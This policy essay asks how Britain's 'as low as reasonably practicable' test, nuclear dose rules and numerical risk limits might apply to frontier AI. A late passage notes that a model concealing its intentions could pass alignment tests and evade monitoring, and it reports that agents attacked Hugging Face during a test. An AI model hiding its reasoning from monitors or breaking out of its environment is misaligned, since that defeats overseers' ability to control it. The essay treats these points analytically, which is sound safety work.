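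Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief nuclear inspector, told S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) that regulators urgently need to provide more certainty and change how they work. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, however, questioned how far the reforms might weaken regulators' independence in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the government's programme rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. Fingleton's examples do show waste in particular projects, but they can't show how much protection Britain would lose by weakening the rule for every project.

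### America drops "as low as reasonably achievable"

The United States is considering a larger change. For about fifty years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required companies, hospitals and universities to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the doses are already within legal limits. ALARA takes economic and social factors into account but has no gross-disproportion test, although the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it broadly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

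In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. According to the American Institute of Physics, his order said these standards led to irrational results, such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels. The Department of Energy abandoned ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC published its own proposed rule in July, which could take effect early in 2027.

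The NRC kept the linear model after finding that the science did not support a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It still proposes to replace ALARA with specified protective measures that become stricter as doses rise. The basic limits would stay the same, but some workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within multi-year limits.

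In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit with a second rule telling people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argues that nobody designing a reactor can tell how slow that is. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, says the rule was a fair idea but became steadily more demanding in practice. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that removing it takes away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public.

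The industry says doses will stay low without ALARA. In WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), the NRC points out that companies save money by keeping doses down, because work in areas with more radiation requires restricted access and extra surveys. That may well be true of existing plants, but the limits alone would allow a lot of risk. The American limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. On the linear model, each year at that dose would add about 1 in 400 to a worker's chance of eventually dying from cancer, compared with HSE's limit of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker's yearly risk of death. Typical doses are far lower, perhaps partly because of ALARA, and it is too early to know whether they will rise without it.

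### What the approach relied on, and what AI has

Oil companies, air forces and nuclear operators could estimate many of their risks from long records of leaks, failures and doses. Frontier AI has no comparable record yet, although recent laws require developers to report some incidents. Unlike oil companies, which cannot repeatedly stage platform fires, AI developers can test a model thousands of times before release. These tests show what a model can do and how it behaves under test conditions. To estimate a yearly chance of deaths from the results, developers must also make assumptions about users, attackers and the safeguards around the model.

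Stable technology gives engineers time to agree on good practice and learn from failures. A reactor design may stay in service for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next. Stability can also be dangerous, as in the Nimrod case, where a long service record made people stop looking for faults. The case also shows the danger of modifying a system without reassessing the whole. An AI developer could make the same mistake when it gives an existing model new tools or access to new networks.

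Frontier AI does not yet have an inspectorate like HSE's. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute employ specialists who test advanced models, but the institute relies largely on developers' cooperation for access. Most people with detailed knowledge of a new model work for the company that built it. An AI regulator would need enough experts of its own to avoid both the superficial inspections that Cullen criticised and the kind of demands that Hitachi-GE faced.

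Regulators have only partial power to stop AI developers' work. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers in Britain, the EU and the United States do not need a regulator to accept their safety case before they train or release one. The timing of an intervention matters more for AI than for oil. When HSE shuts down an oil platform, the danger to its crew largely ends, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or thieves have copied them, other people can go on running the model even if a regulator orders the developer to stop.

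## What do AI laws require now, and how would this test differ?

No AI law applies the full gross-disproportion test to frontier models. Existing laws and proposals use other standards, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same safeguard.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can answer advanced questions about biology. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. The developer could add a screening system, in which a second AI model checks every conversation about biology, blocks dangerous answers and passes doubtful ones to human specialists. The system would cut the yearly chance to 1 in 100,000 and cost $450 million a year in computing, salaries and lost sales. No competitor has such a system, and the developer has never promised one.

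The system would avert 9 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, a round figure somewhat below the ones American agencies use, the benefit is $90 million, a fifth of the cost. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to $900 million, so it has to install the system. With a factor of 3, the limit is $270 million, so it may refuse. These numbers are invented, and they leave out injuries and economic damage. The example also assumes that the risk falls within the middle band, which no regulator has decided.

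The table shows the result under each standard, including the one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill.

| Standard | Status | Must the developer install the system? |
|---|---|---|
| British test, with a factor of 10 | Law for employers, but it may not reach model developers | Yes, if it applies |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | Enacted but not yet in effect; covers particular uses of AI | Probably, if it applies |
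| EU duties for the largest general-purpose models | In effect | Only if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | No, unless it has promised to |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Not if the model's benefits already outweigh its risk |
| Dario Amodei's principles | Proposal | Only if the model has passed a capability threshold |
| American negligence law | In effect, but only after someone is harmed | Probably not |

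### How far British safety law reaches

Britain already has the test in statute, and HSE applies it to AI in the workplace. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects this to include addressing cyber security threats. The 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing methods, so it covers AI without amendment. A warehouse company that uses an AI model to steer its forklifts, for example, must take every precaution the test demands. HSE also oversees the supply of machinery and other products for use at work, including any AI in them.

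HSE's description of its role does not mention companies that train general-purpose models, but those with staff in Britain are employers, so they owe the public the duty in section 3 of the Act. That section covers possible as well as actual danger, so a prosecutor could argue that a company breaches it by releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

The argument has obvious weaknesses. The harm would depend on a criminal choosing to misuse the model, possibly in another country. A company that trains its models in the United States and only sells access to British customers could argue that it does the relevant work outside Britain. HSE is still building its expertise in AI, and its projects so far, such as a trial of safety technology for construction sites, deal with ordinary workplace hazards. Parliament would probably have to legislate for the duty to cover frontier developers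 reliably.

### Reducing risk "as far as technically feasible"

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, policing and running water supplies. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly need labels, and most other uses face no duties. These tiers resemble HSE's bands, but lawmakers assigned AI systems to tiers by type of use. A factory can move down HSE's bands by reducing its risk, whereas a hiring system stays in the high-risk tier however safe its supplier makes it.

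Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must reduce the remaining risk to a level they can judge acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through the system's design, control those they can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and makes no explicit allowance for cost.

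Read literally, this rule would require the screening system, because the system is feasible. It would also require a specialist to check every answer before the user sees it, which is feasible but ruinously expensive. Regulators will need some way to require the screening system without requiring the specialist checks.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised an earlier version of the rule for this reason. The European Commission's draft required suppliers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from EU law on medical devices. The main risk-management standard for those devices had treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised standard ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they were unsure where manufacturers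 should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any economic analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that such a strict standard makes companies less open, because they still stop reducing risk at some point but no longer have to give a principled reason for stopping there. The two scholars preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, and wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable.

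Their argument supports something like ALARP over "as far as possible", but it does not depend on gross disproportion. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would also give companies a stopping point. The British test would still leave some of the uncertainty they complained about, because it has no fixed disproportion factor.

The final Act replaces the draft's "possible" with "technically feasible", which is hardly more lenient. But other parts of Article 9 soften this requirement. The article covers only risks that a supplier can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it mentions "an appropriate balance" in applying the measures. A court could therefore read ALARP into the Act by treating the remaining risk as acceptable once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to install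 the screening system but would not have to hire the specialists to check every answer. This reading is sensible, but the Act doesn't mention gross disproportion. The Act also protects rights such as freedom from discrimination, which are much harder to price than a reduction in deaths.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

Article 9 would not normally cover the developer in the example, because it applies to systems for particular high-risk uses. A separate chapter of the Act deals with general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act does not specify how far the developer must reduce those risks.

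The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory decides in advance how much of each systemic risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of model capability. It must justify its choice and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

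The Code's rule resembles HSE's upper limit more than the duty in the middle band. If the developer's criteria treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the attack as acceptable, the Code does not clearly oblige it to install the $450 million system, or even an equally good one that costs $1 million. If the criteria treat that chance as too high, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back, whatever the cost. Developers write these criteria themselves, but the Commission can challenge them and fine a developer that fails to mitigate systemic risks adequately.

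### American states rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and protects its models from theft. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not set a level to which developers must reduce that risk.

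*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 was therefore written to let companies design their own practices and to give government bodies the power to check their claims, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

Under SB 53, the developer in the example would have to install the screening system only if its own framework promised one. Breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers some reason to promise little. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy.

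The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further. It barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would probably have considered the cost of reducing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to be more like California's law.

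The amended Act appears to no longer ban deployment that poses an unreasonable risk. The text on the New York State Senate's website adopts California's term "catastrophic risk" and has headings for matters such as transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking, but none for a ban on deployment. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the other two as a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure could also help a regulator that later wanted to apply ALARP, because published frameworks show which safeguards developers already use. The regulator could start with those safeguards as candidates for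 good practice.

### A federal bill that compares benefits with risk

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to committee the same day. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is aimed at.

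Unlike the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines how much mitigation is enough. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether it had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

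Under this definition, the benefits of the whole model are compared with its risks, and each safeguard is not assessed separately. Without screening, the model in the example causes 10 expected deaths a year, which is a loss of $100 million. If the model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year, they are fifty times that loss, so the existing mitigation is acceptable. The developer could refuse to install the $450 million system, or even an equally effective one that cost $1 million. Under the gross-disproportion test, it would have to install the $1 million system however useful the model was.

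The results reverse if the model's benefits are worth only $50 million. The mitigation would then be unacceptable under the bill even if the developer had already adopted every available safeguard. The gross-disproportion test alone would require nothing more, although an upper limit on risk might still prohibit the model. This comparison treats the risk as an average yearly loss, but the definition does not require that, so an assessor could give a catastrophe more weight.

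An assessor who found a shortfall would recommend corrective action, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill would fine developers that failed to hire an assessor, give it access or report on its findings. It contains no direct penalty for rejecting a recommendation, and later regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory.

Assessors could lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. They might therefore err on the side of caution and recommend more than the bill's definition requires, much as nuclear companies added controls to satisfy their inspectors. The conservative newsletter amuseonx warns that too few firms may qualify as assessors and that developers may face long waits. It calls for assessors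 to give written reasons when they reject a model.

The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an order suspending or restricting a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could make particular safeguards a condition of using the model, so the Secretary could in effect force the developer to install the screening system, whatever it cost. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, even a 1 in 10,000 chance might qualify, though a court might expect something more urgent before it upheld an order.

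### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's risks depend heavily on how companies build it and how societies govern it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that American AI legislation had largely stalled but could move when Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January.

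The first three principles would require risk assessments that cover internal training and use, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company with access similar to that of employees. The fourth would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the fifth would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

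Under the fifth principle, the developer would have to provide safeguards such as the screening system only if the model had passed a threshold for biological weapons. It would then have to provide safeguards that match the threshold, whatever their cost, or risk a ban. Below the threshold, the principle would not require even a cheap safeguard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, had proposed a different trigger, under which the government could block or deter the deployment of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". That trigger depends on the risk itself, as HSE's upper limit does, but the policy doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as significant.

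Anthropic has begun to act on some of the principles. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, a far shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to impose. Competition may explain the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a legal rule would delay them all. If so, a safeguard burdens a developer less when every developer has to adopt it, which would matter in any calculation of gross disproportion.

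Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought them too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), AI safety experts argue that the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China might otherwise catch up.

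Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would decide what the assessments must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that lawmakers can write reporting requirements that a reluctant company could not game. The gross-disproportion test would make the auditors' task more definite, because they could ask which further safeguards the company considered and why it rejected them, though the company could still exaggerate the costs of those safeguards.

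### Negligence gives cost and risk equal weight

Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every regulation. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, which lets injured people claim compensation. American courts already apply that law to companies in general, so it could cover the developer in the example whether or not Congress passes a new law.

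Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who fails to take the precaution is negligent if:

**B < P × L**

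If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. For the screening system, P × L is $90 million a year, so the developer could refuse to spend $450 million without being negligent. The gross-disproportion test multiplies P × L by the disproportion factor. At a factor of 10, the test and Hand's formula give the same answer for safeguards that cost less than $90 million or more than $900 million. Only the gross-disproportion test requires safeguards that cost between those amounts.

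In real cases, American juries usually decide without a formula what a reasonable person would have done, and some have punished companies that openly weighed deaths against the cost of a repair. A jury might therefore find the developer negligent even if the developer's arithmetic was correct.

The developer also couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that no competitor screens its model this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two coal barges sank in a storm while being towed along the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings that would have kept them in port. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible even though most tug owners did not supply radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available, useful equipment. HSE takes the same view of common practice. But radios were cheap, so the case doesn't show that a court would demand a safeguard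 costing five times its benefit.

Negligence law also applies only after an injury, and the injured person has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. That would be difficult if a criminal had used the model in an attack and the developer could argue that the attack might have succeeded anyway.

Even a developer certain to lose in court might spend less than Hand's formula suggests, because it can't pay out more than it owns. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1 trillion. If the developer is worth $200 billion, the screening system reduces its expected yearly liability by only $18 million, and a purely self-interested company would spend no more than that to avoid being sued. But the system is worth $90 million to the public, and a regulator using a factor of 10 could require the developer to spend up to $900 million on it.

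## How much catastrophic risk from AI would be intolerable, and who decides?

The hypothetical biology model in the last section has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The comparison of laws assumed that this risk was in the middle band, where a developer may weigh a safeguard against its cost. If the risk is above the upper limit, the developer may not reject a safeguard because of its cost, but none of those laws specifies that limit numerically.

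### Why limits on individual risk miss the danger

HSE's limits on individual risk suit a chemical plant, which mostly endangers people nearby, but they hardly constrain a catastrophe whose victims could be anywhere. If the victims were a random sample of the world's population, an event that killed a million people could happen about once every 15 months without raising anyone's yearly risk above the public limit of 1 in 10,000.

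If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The individual limit would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year, or about 1% over a century.

HSE adopted a separate limit for societal risk because its individual limits had this gap. It noted that an activity can pose little risk to each person on average while the total risk across the population is more than society will accept, as the public reaction to a railway disaster may show.

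### Plotting frequency against deaths

Safety engineers usually show societal risk on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N people or more. The curve never rises from left to right, because every event that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 50. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and treat the risk as intolerable if any part of the curve is above that line.

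In 2001 HSE proposed one point on such a limit. The risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk there was just tolerable.

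HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit risks such as a dam burst or a crush at a sports stadium. It is even less certain to suit AI models, so applying it to them can only illustrate the method.

A single point is also not enough. Suppose a chemical site could have two serious accidents, one that would kill 60 people and happens on average once in 10,000 years, and one that would kill 1,000 and happens once in 50,000 years. Together, accidents that kill 50 or more happen about once in 8,300 years, so the site passes. But the criterion has no separate limit for accidents that kill 1,000, so the regulator can't use it to judge whether once in 50,000 years is rare enough for them.

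### Extending the limit to larger catastrophes

To answer that, the regulator has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. Starting from HSE's point, a simple rule is:

**F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵏ**

An event that kills twice as many people must be half as frequent if k is 1, and a quarter as frequent if k is 2. The last column of the table divides the k = 1 limit equally among five AI developers.

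| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit if k = 1 | Yearly limit if k = 2 | One developer's fifth, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 500 million |

With k = 1, the number of deaths multiplied by the permitted yearly frequency is always 0.01, so the rule treats one accident that kills 1,000 people the same as twenty that kill 50 each. With k = 2, which the Netherlands has used for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, the single accident counts as much worse. For an accident that kills a million people, the limit is 20,000 times stricter with k = 2 than with k = 1, so the choice of k matters far more than whether HSE should have started from 1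 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000. No experiment can settle that choice, because k expresses how much worse people think it is for many to die at once.

Either version changes the result for the biology model. At 100,000 deaths, the more lenient limit is 1 in 10 million a year, and the model's risk is a thousand times that. Even with the $450 million screening system, the risk would be a hundred times the limit. The developer could no longer argue about whether screening is worth the money, because it would have to find much stronger safeguards or stop selling the model.

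### One limit, several developers

HSE applies its limit to a single activity that it assesses as a whole, such as everything one company makes and stores at one chemical site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. AI has no obvious equivalent. A regulator could apply the limit to each model, each company or the whole industry.

With k = 1, the limit for events that kill 1,000 people or more is 1 in 100,000. If that limit covers the whole industry, five developers with equal shares get 1 in 500,000 each. If each company may use the full limit, their combined risk can reach 1 in 20,000. If each model may use it and each company runs four models, the total can reach 1 in 5,000, which is the frequency HSE would allow for accidents that kill 50.

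A limit per model is the easiest to apply, since a regulator can check it at each release. But a company could double its allowance by releasing two models, and some dangers involve several models at once. For example, thieves who break into a company's network might copy all of its models. A limit per company covers such dangers, as well as models that the company uses only internally, but it still allows the total risk to the public to grow whenever another company enters the market.

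HSE applies its criterion to each chemical site separately and does not divide a national total among them. That is defensible when an explosion at one site mainly hurts people nearby, but every frontier developer exposes the same world population to risk. This is a strong reason to start with a limit for the whole industry, which someone must then divide among developers. Equal shares would let a company with a thousand customers create as much risk as one with a billion. Shares in proportion to size would favour incumbents, and a new developer would need some of the allowance that existing ones already hold. A workable compromise might be for the government to set the total and a regulator to set each company's limit, revising the limits as firms enter and leave the industry.

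New models may also warrant a tighter limit than those already in use. HSE usually advises against new housing near a hazardous plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing planning permission is cheaper than making an existing development safer. Holding back an unreleased model may likewise cost less than withdrawing one that thousands of businesses depend on, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

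### What other industries limit

Regulators in other industries often set limits on the chance of a failure that could lead to deaths, rather than on deaths themselves. Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They report that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French threshold for reactor failure is stricter, at 1 in 100,000. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues note, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

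An AI regulator could do the same by limiting the yearly chance that somebody steals a model's weights, or that a malicious group acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. Analysts would not have to predict how many people the group would kill, but the regulator would still need some idea of the likely deaths to set the limits.

Behrens and Özcan found a similar division of labour across the industries they studied. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies must show that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. Britain's nuclear regulator is a partial exception, because it relies less on numerical thresholds than on ALARP and judges each site individually. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies, by contrast, mainly govern themselves.

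Several industries got their thresholds only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. This pattern is a good argument for setting limits on AI early. It is weaker evidence that the thresholds themselves prevent accidents, because the same industries also have licences, inspections and long engineering experience.

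### Should the limit be a number at all?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for using risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Such a threshold ties a company's decisions to society's concerns, and lets the company compare very different dangers on one scale and spend its safety budget where the risk is greatest. A company that fixes its limit in advance will also find it harder to persuade itself, once a profitable model is ready, that the remaining risk is acceptable. And because the threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can replace early ones that turn out to work badly.

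Their main objection is that estimates of AI risk are extremely hard to make. The technology is also general-purpose, so the same model can do both harm and good in many fields. A company under a strict limit gains from producing a low estimate. Whoever picks the number also has to decide how far benefits may offset harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

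A fixed risk limit stops a company from persuading itself to accept a higher one, but the same commercial pressure then pushes the company to underestimate the risk, which outsiders may find harder to see. Risk thresholds would therefore work much better if someone other than the developer made or checked the estimate.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a limited role for risk thresholds, mainly as a basis for setting capability thresholds. Analysts would work backwards from the risk limit. Suppose that one malicious group a year tries to use a model for an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that the model's help would let it succeed one time in 100. To keep the risk within 1 in 100,000 a year, the safeguards may let the group through no more than once in 1,000 attempts. If the model's help gave the group only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the model would need no safeguards against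 this attack. The capability threshold belongs at the level of ability above which the model would need them.

Companies could also compare risk estimates directly with the limit. Until the estimates improve, though, Koessler and colleagues would let the result inform the decision but not determine it. The upper limit has a much stronger role in HSE's scheme.

### Can anyone check such small probabilities?

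Experience alone can't confirm any of the limits in the table. If an event has not happened in n years of operation, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its yearly frequency is below about 3/n. Confirming a yearly frequency below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 years without the event, or 60,000 years for each of five developers.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem and deal with it by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures. Suppose that a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and that the automatic shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failing is 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers can estimate each part from tests and from records of similar equipment, without having to observe the combined failure.

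Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. At Three Mile Island, operators misread what the reactor was doing and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff disabled one safety device after another to run an experiment. In both accidents, a single human mistake defeated several protections that had seemed independent.

AI developers also rely on several protections at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system of four layers in which the others can prevent or limit harm if one fails. If four independent layers each failed once in 100 attempts, all four would fail together once in 100 million. But by concealing its intentions, a model might both pass its alignment tests and evade monitoring. If one such cause defeated every layer once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000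 rather than 1 in 100 million.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. It counts a model as harder to monitor if the model leaves an intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. In July 2026, its agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI concluded from this that it should not rely on isolated computing environments alone to contain a highly capable model.

Large numbers of tests help with some risks. If a misuse filter blocks all of 3 million test attacks, its failure rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1 in a million. With 1,000 real attempts a year, the yearly chance that at least one gets through could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To meet the 1 in 10 million limit for an attack that kills 100,000 people, the developer would have to show that at most 1 in 10,000 breaches would lead to such an attack. The tests don't measure that, and real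 attackers will look for methods that the testers didn't try.

The argument in a safety case may also be wrong, and when the calculated risk is very small, the quality of that argument matters more than the calculated figure. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

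The British government's own specialists are far less precise. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister read MPs a letter from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that it remained "highly uncertain" about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on Politico's reporting, adds that AISI knew of no reliable evidence that existing methods are enough to control substantially more powerful systems.

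Nobody can now verify that a frontier model meets a risk limit of 1 in 100 million, or probably even 1 in 100,000. Showing that a model exceeds a limit is much easier. If testers get past a filter once in 50 attempts and the instructions they obtain would work, a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to conclude that the risk is too high. A numerical limit could therefore help regulators reject the most dangerous models, even though meeting it in such a check would be little proof that a model is safe.

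Better records would narrow the gap. Offshore oil and gas leaks gave HSE a way to measure danger between disasters, and escapes from test environments or failed theft attempts could do the same for AI. These records would be most useful if developers had to report near misses as well as accidents.

### Who decides now?

For now, developers mostly set their own limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. The company has used these powers against its commercial interest,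 for example by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI still chooses the standard, assesses the model and profits from its release.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for this to change. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards they require.

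According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would set the limits, and a new regulator would enforce them. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. MPs had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants the public to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge the limits, and who acts if a company exceeds them. It called for a bill in the next session of Parliament.

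Some developers accept part of this argument. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* reports that OpenAI prefers democratically accountable standards and independent verification to letting the leading companies largely choose their own rules. The article also notes that OpenAI has a commercial interest in such standards, since a very rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than its smaller rivals.

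### Experts, the public or an international body?

Experts have a claim to set the limit because few other people can follow the evidence on biological weapons or loss of control. But they still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs. Even if they agreed on every probability, they would have no special authority to choose k, or to decide what chance of a million deaths is acceptable in exchange for better medicines.

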